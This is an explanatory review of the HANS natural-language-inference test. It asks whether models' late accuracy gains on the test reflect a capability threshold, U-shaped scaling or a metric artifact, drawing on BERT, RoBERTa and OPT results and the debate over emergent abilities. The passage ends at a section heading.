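# Late accuracy gains on the HANS inference test: capability threshold, U-shaped scaling or metric artifact?

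## What is the HANS test, and which scaling curves are being compared?

HANS, published in 2019, is a set of 30,000 English sentence pairs that tests whether a language model judges inference by what sentences mean or by the words they share. Small models score about 50% on it, which looks like random guessing. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, found that making a small model nearly ten times larger barely changed its score, and that accuracy rose only in models larger than that. This rise can be interpreted in more than one way, and the choice between interpretations depends a good deal on how the test is designed and scored.

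### The task and the training data

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. "Entailment" means the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" means the premise rules it out, and "neutral" means it does neither. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, give an example of each. "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". "okay well i live in Carrollton" is neutral towards "I have a house in Carrollton", since the speaker might rent a flat.

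All three pairs come from MNLI, the Multi-Genre NLI dataset, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has about 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. The premises come from ten kinds of text, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides and fiction. For each premise, a crowd worker wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The three labels are therefore about equally common, and random guessing scores roughly a third. Four other workers relabelled each development and test pair. Individual labels agreed with the majority label 88.7% of the time, so a perfect score is not a realistic target.

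Researchers train most of the models in this literature in two stages. BERT, the Google model central to the early work, first learns to fill in hidden words in a very large body of text. Researchers then add a small classifier that scores each of the three labels, and continue training the whole network on MNLI, a step called fine-tuning. A fine-tuned BERT labels about 84% of unseen MNLI pairs correctly. This is its in-distribution accuracy, because the unseen pairs come from the same process as the training pairs. It doesn't measure how well the model would do on pairs from another process, where the regularities of crowd-written hypotheses no longer hold.

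### Three heuristics and 30,000 pairs

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were reaching high MNLI scores by using crude rules about the form of the two sentences, and they named three such rules.

The broadest heuristic is lexical overlap, which assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. It correctly predicts that "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", but it also wrongly predicts that "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctors".

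The subsequence heuristic applies when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. It fails on "The senator near the lawyer danced", which contains the words "the lawyer danced" but doesn't imply that the lawyer danced. The constituent heuristic is narrower and applies when the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. It fails on sentences such as "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", which doesn't imply that the actor slept. Each heuristic is a special case of the one before it, so all three can be called the overlap shortcut, the rule of answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words.

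There was good reason to expect models to learn the lexical overlap rule, because it is usually right on the MNLI training pairs it applies to. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs where it gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one. The counts were 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence rule, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent rule. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples to the lexical overlap rule, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model can get those right with a second crude rule that predicts contradiction whenever this happens. That leaves at most 128 pairs, about one in 3,000 of the training set, to teach a model that shared words are not enough for entailment.

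For each heuristic, HANS has five sentence templates on which the rule succeeds and five on which it fails, each filled with 1,000 different combinations of words. This gives 10,000 pairs per heuristic and 30,000 in all. The overlap shortcut is always right on the half that are entailed and always wrong on the half that are not. Every noun in the core vocabulary is a plausible subject for every verb, because otherwise a model could reject a sentence like "The book read the student" as absurd without looking at the premise. Where a template depends on a verb's grammar, the verb occurs at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction that matters.

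People find the HANS pairs harder than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers scored about the same on entailed pairs (75%) as on non-entailed pairs (77%), whereas a model using the overlap shortcut would do much better on the entailed pairs.

### The result in 2019

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and ran them on HANS. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order. ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN combines phrases along a parse tree, and BERT is the pretrained model described above. The last column below is the plain average of the six HANS categories.

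| Model | MNLI | Entailed half: lexical / subsequence / constituent | Non-entailed half: lexical / subsequence / constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99 / 100 / 97% | 1 / 2 / 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98 / 100 / 99% | 1 / 2 / 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96 / 96 / 93% | 2 / 6 / 11% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 95 / 99 / 98% | 16 / 4 / 16% | 55% |

The models answered "entailment" to nearly everything. BERT did so a little less often, and its few successes were concentrated in particular templates. It got 39% on one built around "and" ("the actor and the doctor saw the artist, so the actor saw the doctor") and 49% on clauses after "if" and similar words, but 0% on pairs that swap subject and object.

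A second experiment in the same paper suggests that this failure was mostly not due to inability. The team retrained each model on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs that were made from the HANS templates but did not appear in the test. BERT then scored 100% in all six categories, and ESIM very nearly did. Both networks could evidently separate the pairs after training on similar examples. It is less clear what they learned, because memorising the thirty templates would produce the same score. When the team left some templates out of the extra training data, BERT did well on some of those templates and scored 0% on others.

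### Turning three labels into two

A model fine-tuned on MNLI chooses among three labels, "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", but HANS has only "entailment" and "non-entailment". Its creators merged neutral and contradiction because they could not always tell the two apart. For example, "The judge helped the actor" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, so the pair is strictly neutral. But the wording suggests that the actor did not, and NLI annotators often label such pairs as contradiction.

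The scoring rule takes whichever of the three labels has the highest score and then converts "neutral" or "contradiction" into "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues also tried adding the probabilities of "neutral" and "contradiction" before comparing the total with "entailment", but saw little difference because their models nearly always put more than half of the probability on one label. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) still applies the original rule to Llama-2-7B, a model about sixty times the size of the BERT above.

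The merging has a consequence for what counts as chance. Take a system that ignores the sentences and answers "entailment" with a fixed probability *q*. It scores *q* on the entailed half and 1 − *q* on the non-entailed half, and because the halves are equal in size its overall score is

½·*q* + ½·(1 − *q*) = ½

whatever *q* is. A pure user of the overlap shortcut has *q* = 1 on this test and scores 100%, 0% and 50% overall. A system that guesses evenly among three labels has *q* = ⅓, so it scores 33% on the entailed half, 67% on the other and again 50% overall. Bhargava and colleagues point out this lean towards "non-entailment" in a footnote, and for that reason report the average of the two halves.

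An overall score of 50% can come from a model that always follows the shortcut or from one that has learned nothing. The score on the non-entailed half can also mislead on its own. The original paper sets chance at 50% for that half, but a three-label model that rises from 0% to 60% there has stopped following the shortcut consistently and still scores below random guessing among the three labels. Its score on the entailed half shows whether it can tell the pairs apart. If it still scores 95% there, its overall accuracy is 77.5% and it clearly can. If it has dropped to 40%, its overall accuracy is back at 50% and it has only changed which answer it gives more often.

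*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on HANS and other NLI sets using prompts instead of fine-tuned classifiers. It compared the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters listed in the prompt. When the prompt lists only the two HANS labels, no labels need to be merged, and a model that guesses evenly between them scores 50% on each half of HANS.

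### Four shapes of curve

A scaling curve plots a score against scale, which can mean the number of parameters in a model, the amount of training data or the computation used in training. Work on HANS uses model size, length of fine-tuning and accuracy on MNLI as axes, though the last two are less common in the scaling literature.

**Smooth improvement** means that the score rises steadily with scale, so a simple formula fitted to small models predicts the scores of larger ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth improvement in only 18 (39%).

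In a **flat, then rising** curve, the score stays near chance over a range of scales and then climbs well above it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses this shape to identify emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger models have. Lourie and colleagues call the same shape "breakthrough" scaling.

**Inverse scaling** means that the score falls as models get larger or better trained. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) used a public contest to collect eleven tasks that show this pattern. Scores on these tasks fell while the models' general ability to predict text improved.

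In **U-shaped scaling**, the score first falls and then recovers at larger scale. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the eleven contest tasks on a model trained with about five times more computation and found this shape in six of them. They tentatively suggest that an easier task hidden inside the real one misleads medium-sized models.

The scores in this table are invented. Each column stands for a model ten times larger than the one to its left, and guessing would score 50% on the test.

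| Shape | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth improvement | 52% | 60% | 68% | 76% | 84% |
| Flat, then rising | 50% | 50% | 51% | 67% | 84% |
| Inverse scaling | 50% | 43% | 37% | 31% | 26% |
| U-shaped scaling | 50% | 43% | 37% | 58% | 84% |

The last two rows are identical up to the third model, so someone who tested only the first three models could not tell them apart. Testing only the three largest models would show the rise in the U-shaped row but not the fall before it.

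An average score can also stay flat while its parts change. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the questions of several tasks by difficulty. Scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easy ones at first rose and then fell. For a while these changes cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. The same could happen on HANS, because its overall score averages two halves, and the overlap shortcut raises accuracy on one and lowers it on the other.

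### The question and three candidate answers

On HANS, the overall score looks most like the second row of the table, staying near 50% through the smaller models and then rising. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) reports a similar pattern within a single training run, with models adopting the overlap shortcut early in fine-tuning and dropping it later. Most of these measurements date from 2019 to 2023 and concern models with at most a few hundred million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. The basic pattern still holds for models of that size. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) applied standard MNLI fine-tuning to BERT-base and got about 52% on HANS, against 74% for RoBERTa-base, a model of similar size with more extensive pretraining.

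A capability threshold could explain why accuracy stays flat and then rises late. On this explanation, models can use sentence structure to decide whether one sentence follows from another only above some size or amount of training. Accuracy would then stay flat because models really lack this ability, and rise when they gain it.

Another explanation is that the curve is a metric artifact. Accuracy depends only on which label the model ranks highest, so the probability of the right answer could rise slowly for a long time without changing any predictions, then change thousands of them within a short stretch of the axis. In that case, a continuous metric such as loss, which moves with the probabilities, would improve throughout. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, summarize the evidence from other tasks as showing that well-chosen metrics remove some, but not all,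 of the irregularity in scaling curves. This does not settle whether the curve for any particular test is an artifact.

The remaining possible explanation is U-shaped scaling. In this account, very weak models have not yet learned the overlap shortcut, somewhat better models learn it, which lowers their accuracy on the non-entailed half of the test, and the late rise is a recovery from that drop. For this to be true, accuracy would have to fall at some point before the flat part of the curve.

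These answers can overlap. A recovery could involve a threshold, and Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that a large model's ability to avoid the misleading task may itself count as emergent. A U-shape in accuracy could also look gentler, or disappear, under another metric.

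## How does HANS accuracy change with model size and training?

### Model size

Bhargava and colleagues tested the widest range of sizes. They fine-tuned ten pretrained models on MNLI and scored each on all of HANS. Six are versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa and two of ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer and so has few parameters for its depth. The team trained every model both with the Hugging Face library's standard code and with its own code. The figures below are averages over at least three runs.

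| Model | Parameters | MNLI, standard code | HANS, standard code | HANS, own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4M | 64.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| BERT-mini | 11.3M | 72.3% | 51.0% | 52.3% |
| BERT-small | 29.1M | 76.5% | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| BERT-medium | 41.7M | 79.6% | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 110M | 83.7% | 54.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 340M | 85.9% | 72.0% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125M | 87.5% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
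| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 90.3% | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| ALBERT-base | 11M | 83.1% | 66.6% | 69.2% |
| ALBERT-large | 17M | 85.1% | 70.6% | 70.5% |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, MNLI accuracy climbs by 15 points and HANS accuracy by one or two. The size at which HANS accuracy then jumps, and so where a capability threshold would appear to lie, depends on the training code. With the standard code, BERT-base (110 million parameters) is still close to chance, and the jump comes between BERT-base and BERT-large. With Bhargava and colleagues' own code, BERT-base already reaches 69%, so the jump comes one size earlier. The two BERT-base models have the same architecture and almost the same MNLI accuracy (83.7% and 84%). Bhargava and colleagues note that previously published HANS scores for plain BERT-base ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%.

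The models are also too far apart in size to show whether accuracy jumps at some size between them or climbs steadily. BERT-base is 2.6 times as large as BERT-medium, and BERT-large is three times as large as BERT-base.

Parameter count seems unlikely to be the quantity that must cross a threshold. ALBERT-base has about as many parameters as BERT-mini but scores 16 to 17 points higher. RoBERTa-base is barely larger than BERT-base but scores 19 points higher with the standard code. Depth and pretraining both seem to matter, but among the BERT models each either varies with size or stays fixed, which makes size look more decisive than it is.

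### Length of fine-tuning

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar) varied both model size and training length. Each model was fine-tuned on MNLI and tested on only the lexical-overlap third of HANS, after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and after six. The table gives medians over six runs per model with different seeds, three at one learning rate and three at a slightly higher one. Its last column averages the two halves of the lexical-overlap subset.

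| Model | Epochs | MNLI development set | Entailed half | Non-entailed half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 1 | 64.0% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 50.1% |
| BERT-tiny | 6 | 68.6% | 97.6% | 2.7% | 50.2% |
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 50.5% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 52.8% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 59.4% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75.3% |
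| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 54.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 90.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 96.0% |

RoBERTa-base shows the clearest late rise within training. Between the first and sixth epochs, its accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS rises from 9.7% to 76.8%, while its accuracy on the entailed half falls by 1.4 points. MNLI accuracy changes by only 1.2 points over the same epochs, so someone watching only the development set would barely notice a change.

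BERT-base makes a similar gain on the non-entailed half, 40 points, but loses 35 points on the entailed half. After six epochs it answers "entailment" much less often, but its sensitivity (d′), which measures how well it separates the two kinds of pair regardless of which answer it favours, barely changes, from 0.13 to 0.14. BERT-mini and BERT-medium end up close to BERT-base, with 64% and 71% on the entailed half and 35% and 34% on the non-entailed half.

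This affects the paper's headline measure. Bandel and colleagues define reliance on the shortcut as accuracy on the entailed half minus accuracy on the non-entailed half. A model that ignores the sentences and answers "entailment" with probability *q* gets

*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

on this measure, so its reliance falls to zero at *q* = ½ although it has learned nothing about inference. BERT-base shows the largest drop in reliance in the whole study, 75.2 points, for a gain of about two points in average accuracy. The finding that models abandon the shortcut with longer training holds up well for BERT-large and both RoBERTas. For the smaller BERTs, what the data show is mainly that they stop saying "entailment" so often.

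Epochs are also an unreliable unit for comparing studies. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT-base for five epochs in 2026 and got only 52.4% on HANS, with 84.6% on MNLI, whereas Bhargava and colleagues reached 69% on HANS after four. One likely reason is batch size, the number of examples used in each update of the weights. Ravuru and Srivastava list an effective batch size of 1,024 pairs, which gives about 1,900 updates in five epochs. At the batch size of 32 that Bandel and colleagues used, a single epoch has more than 12,000 updates. Measured in updates, the 2026 model is early in training, and its HANS score is about what one would expect from the table above.

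According to Bandel and colleagues, the earlier *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations Using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani, Gella and He, 2020) found that larger models and longer fine-tuning help only marginally. Bandel and colleagues disagree, describing the change as consistent and far from marginal. Its size depends largely on the model and the score, since BERT-base gains only two points while RoBERTa-base gains 33. Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models gain their advantage in pretraining, while Tu and colleagues credit the few MNLI pairs that contradict the shortcut.

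### Accuracy on MNLI

Models that are larger or trained longer also do better on MNLI, so HANS accuracy might simply follow MNLI accuracy, staying flat up to some level and rising beyond it. The table of ten models partly fits this idea. Every model below 83% on MNLI scores under 53% on HANS, and every model above 85% on MNLI scores at least 70% on HANS.

Within the upper range, though, MNLI accuracy predicts little about HANS accuracy. RoBERTa-base after one epoch and BERT-large after six have nearly the same MNLI accuracy (85.9% and 85.8%) but average 55% and 75% on the lexical-overlap pairs. The fine-tuning method also matters. Bhargava and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base with adapters, small new layers that are trained while the pretrained weights stay frozen. In a single run, this version scored 86.3% on MNLI, about one point below ordinary fine-tuning, and 57.2% on HANS, 16 points below.

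The same team found that HANS accuracy can also fall as training data are added. They sorted MNLI pairs by how confident a model was in the correct label during training, then trained on the low-confidence pairs. RoBERTa-large did well on both MNLI and HANS with about a quarter of the training set, but its HANS accuracy collapsed when they added another 13% of the data. When they used pairs on which confidence fluctuated, RoBERTa learned to do well on HANS after 5% of the data but lost that ability before reaching 60% on MNLI. They found no amount of data that let BERT-base do similarly well on both.

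Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, fine-tuned BERT models of five sizes on subsets of MNLI and of SNLI, an older inference dataset. They varied the size of the subsets and interpolated between the results to compare models with equal accuracy on the dataset they were trained on. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given accuracy, but at equal accuracy they did no better on average than smaller models on other inference tests.

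That result does not rule out a rise on HANS. HANS is only one of the test sets in the average, alongside ordinary inference sets not designed to defeat the overlap shortcut, and Liu and colleagues warn that single test sets can behave differently from the average. Their method also removes any gain on HANS that comes with a gain on MNLI. Their results do cast doubt on the assumption that a larger model is generally more robust at the same MNLI accuracy. More pretraining data did help in their experiments. Among RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), those with more data did better on other inference tests at equal accuracy. This fits the large gap between RoBERTa-base and BERT-base.

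### Size when there are only 16 examples

In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) gave seven OPT models only 16 training pairs. These text-generating models range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. All seven had the same pretraining data, which removes one confounder present in the BERT and RoBERTa comparison. For each size, they drew ten different sets of examples.

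Mosbach and colleagues compared two ways of using those 16 examples. In fine-tuning, the model trains on the 16 pairs for 40 epochs and learns to answer "Yes" or "No". In prompting, also called in-context learning, the 16 solved pairs appear in the prompt before the test pair, and the model's weights do not change. They dropped MNLI's neutral pairs, so the models choose between two labels, and they tested on the lexical-overlap part of HANS.

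When prompted with MNLI examples, most models stayed near 50% on HANS. Only the 30-billion-parameter model generalised well, and it did so in 4 of the 10 runs. Averaging its HANS accuracy over the ten runs would hide this split. Its average accuracy on MNLI was 71.4%, so it had learned a fair amount about the task even in the runs where it did poorly on HANS.

How well fine-tuning does on HANS depends on which saved version of the model is picked from each run. When Mosbach and colleagues picked by MNLI accuracy, only the largest models did well, and their average scores were modest. The fine-tuned models beat the smallest prompted model, which is close to chance, by 10 points at 6.7 billion parameters, 11 at 13 billion and 7 at 30 billion. At 30 billion, fine-tuning and prompting were equal on average. Picking the version that scored best on HANS made fine-tuning look much better, and in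 most runs the models of these three sizes did at least as well on HANS as on MNLI. Fifty labelled examples were enough to identify the good versions of a 13-billion-parameter model, but picking by HANS score uses knowledge of the test that training on MNLI alone would not provide.

Increasing the number of training pairs to 128 raised the smallest models' accuracy on MNLI, but their HANS accuracy stayed low. The larger models improved on both.

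In these experiments, accuracy rises at much larger model sizes than in the BERT results. With all of MNLI as training data, BERT's accuracy rises above chance somewhere between 42 and 340 million parameters. With 16 examples and selection by MNLI accuracy, fine-tuned OPT models clearly rise above chance only between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, and prompted ones need 30 billion to succeed occasionally. The comparison is rough because OPT differs from BERT in more than size. Still, a difference of more than tenfold is hard to reconcile with a fixed size at which models become able to use sentence structure.

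Prompting a newer model gave similar results. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) tested Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by giving it eight solved examples. Its best overall accuracy on HANS was 56%. It scored only about 60% on ordinary inference pairs, so the low HANS score reflects general weakness at the task as much as the overlap shortcut.

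### Uneven gains across heuristics and tasks

Gupta and colleagues mainly studied fine-tuning. They trained 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, using three seeds for each. Among models with at least 85% accuracy on data like their training data, the best HANS scores were 98.9% on lexical overlap, 71.2% on the constituent heuristic and 70.3% on the subsequence heuristic.

Their summary also lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which can't be right because the three parts average 80.1% even with the best model for each. The figure appears to repeat the lexical-overlap score. The 80.1% average also agrees with other work. Bhargava and colleagues report 80 to 82% for RoBERTa-large on all of HANS, and Bandel and colleagues report 96% for it on lexical overlap. Together, these results would leave an average of 72 to 75% for the other two heuristics.

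The most impressive gains are on pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", where the hypothesis rearranges the premise. Models do much worse when the hypothesis is an intact piece of the premise, as in "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced". Mosbach and colleagues tested only lexical overlap because preliminary runs showed similar trends on the other parts of HANS, but models evidently reach different accuracy levels on those parts. Anyone who attributes the gains to a capability threshold for "using syntax" would have to explain why models pass it for one heuristic and get stuck at 70% on the others.

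Better training data seems to improve accuracy on the harder parts of HANS, subsequence and constituent, more than greater model size does. In the appendix to Gupta and colleagues' study, DeBERTa-v3-base, with 184 million parameters, gets 98.5% on lexical overlap after training on MNLI. T5-11B, about sixty times larger, gets 98.9% after training on SNLI. The scores of about 70% on the other two parts come from models with 435 million and 2.8 billion parameters, also trained on SNLI. When the team instead trained T5-11B on WANLI, a dataset produced by crowd workers and a language model together, it reached 97.8% on subsequence and 79.1% on constituent. Its overall HANS score was 92.0%, though it scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test pairs.

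PAWS is the closest match to HANS for paraphrase detection. Its pairs share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Bandel and colleagues trained models on question pairs from Quora and tested them on PAWS. After six epochs, RoBERTa-large recognised 94.8% of the true paraphrases but rejected only 23.9% of the false ones. Their best model, ELECTRA-large, rejected 42.0% and had an overall accuracy of 56.6%. Since only about 28% of these pairs are paraphrases, always answering "no" would score about 72%.

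Larger models also do poorly on PAWS. The best result Gupta and colleagues report is 50.9%, from a model with about 93% accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs. Most few-shot models in the study by Mosbach and colleagues did no better than always giving the majority answer even on the Quora pairs, so their PAWS results are weak evidence about the shortcut. If models became sensitive to word order in general once they were large enough, PAWS accuracy should have risen along with HANS accuracy. Large models may have this ability and the Quora data may do too little to make them use it, but then size alone would not explain the HANS gains.

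In reading comprehension, accuracy on questions where word overlap misleads rose with each increase in model size but barely changed after the first epoch of training. Bandel and colleagues built a set of 365 questions that share most of their content words with a passage, and asked models whether the passage answers them. On the unanswerable questions, where overlap misleads, small, base and large versions of ELECTRA got 31%, 54% and 71% after one epoch. Five more epochs changed each figure by about one percentage point. The team found signs that ELECTRA-large relied more heavily on overlap halfway through the first epoch, so the shift away from overlap may come earlier in this task.

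### HANS scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent scores for models fine-tuned in the usual way look much like the old ones. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes a fine-tuned model that answers "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS pairs. Because only half the pairs are entailed, its accuracy can be at most 55.3%. With an abstract meaning representation (a graph of who does what in each sentence) added to the text, the model answered "non-entailment" on about 87% of pairs, which limits its accuracy to about 63%. The study found no improvement in generalisation.

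Newer language models also do poorly on HANS when fine-tuned on little task data. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned a LLaMA and a Qwen model on a small part of MNLI, and they scored 39.2% and 45.1% on the non-entailed half of HANS. The study's own method, which adds general plain-language guidance about the task to the training signal, raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%. Overall HANS accuracy rose too, so the gain did not come only from predicting "non-entailment" more often. RoBERTa-large, a much older model, gets 92.4% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs after six epochs on all of MNLI, so recent pretraining evidently does not make up for a small fine-tuning set. These scores do not indicate how well frontier models in late 2026 would do, because those models are far stronger and are mostly used without fine-tuning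 on MNLI.

Researchers still use HANS to test methods for removing shortcuts. The best method in the comparison by Ravuru and Srivastava combines the main model with a second one that sees only the suspicious surface features, so that learning them helps the main model less. It raised HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT-base and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa-base. The BERT-base result is still below the 69% that Bhargava and colleagues got from the same model with ordinary fine-tuning. Bandel and colleagues had argued in 2022 that larger models with enough training should be the baseline for such methods.

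## What did the dispute over emergent abilities establish?

HANS accuracy stays flat and then rises, and in 2022 researchers began to argue about curves of this shape on many other tests. Some took them as a sign that language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow, while others attributed the jumps to the scoring method. Both were partly right. A scoring rule can make steady progress look like a jump, and probably did in many published cases, but some flat stretches remain when a continuous metric replaces accuracy. An accuracy curve alone therefore can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Most of the evidence comes from models of 2020 to 2024, which are weak by the standards of late 2026.

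### Sharp and unpredictable

Wei and colleagues describe arithmetic (three-digit addition and subtraction, and two-digit multiplication) as an emergent ability. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stay close to zero while training compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then jump at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jump at 68 billion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of this research, cites figures for three-digit addition alone: 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

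Their definition of an emergent ability has two parts. Sharpness means that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once. Unpredictability means that extending the curve from smaller models could not have predicted the scale at which this happens. A curve can have one property without the other. If a formula fitted to small models correctly predicts the scale at which a steep climb occurs, the climb is sharp but predictable.

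Wei and colleagues accept that an ability can emerge at different parameter counts in different models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM beats chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) do not. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. The critical size on HANS also varies between model families. This does not refute emergence in their sense, but it counts against the stronger idea that an ability needs a particular model size.

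### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the metric. Their argument starts from the observation that a model's loss usually falls smoothly with scale. Suppose the loss on each token is

ℓ(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^α,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is positive and α is negative. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so this probability is *p* = e^(−ℓ), and it rises smoothly too. Now take a task whose answer is *L* tokens long, such as a sum with *L* digits, and give credit only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent of one another,

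exact match ≈ *p*^*L*.

For an answer of five tokens this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Exact match | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 86% | 0.15 |

Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 points to exact match, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. The last column is *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line as *p* rises. It approximates what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. Exact match plotted against model size stays flat and then jumps, while the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs falls steadily.

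Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) avoid this problem by defining *p* as the chance of getting a step right when all the earlier steps were right. If that chance is the same at every step, the formula is exact. They also give its slope, *L*·*p*^(*L*−1). With five steps, the slope is about 0.3 at *p* = 0.5 and 3.3 at *p* = 0.9, so the same small gain in *p* raises exact-match accuracy about ten times as much in the better model.

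The argument has to be different for multiple-choice tests such as HANS, because each question has only one answer to get right. On a question with two options, the score stays at 0 when the probability of the correct option rises from 0.30 to 0.49, then becomes 1 when the probability reaches 0.51. The score on one question therefore jumps, but the average over a whole test jumps only if many questions pass 0.5 at about the same scale. Otherwise, the average climbs gradually.

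Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers often have too few test questions and too few large models. If a model gets each of five tokens right with probability 0.2, its exact-match accuracy is 0.03%, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 1,000 questions and appear unable to do the task. If the next model up is ten times larger, any change between the two sizes looks like a single step.

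### Three tests of the objection

The first test used four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. Token edit distance, computed from the same outputs, improved smoothly. When the team generated more test questions, even the smallest model was above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as *p*^*L* predicts. This is good evidence for the formula but weaker evidence that the curves are smooth, because only four models were tested and the largest is 26 times the size of the next largest.

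The second test was a survey of published BIG-Bench results. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if the jumps reflected what models can do, they should appear under all reasonable metrics. But at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics produced any. Over 92% of the emergent abilities on a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. How much this means depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. The team also rescored tasks on which LaMDA seemed to jump under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the true answer.

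For the third test, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the curve jumped. Networks that classify handwritten characters also seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

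Schaeffer and colleagues are careful about this. They say outright that language models may have emergent abilities, and that their claim concerns some of the reported ones. They also raise the problem of multiple comparisons: with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combination will probably show a jump by luck. (The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million, but its own figures multiply to roughly 90,000.)

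### Doubts about the new curves

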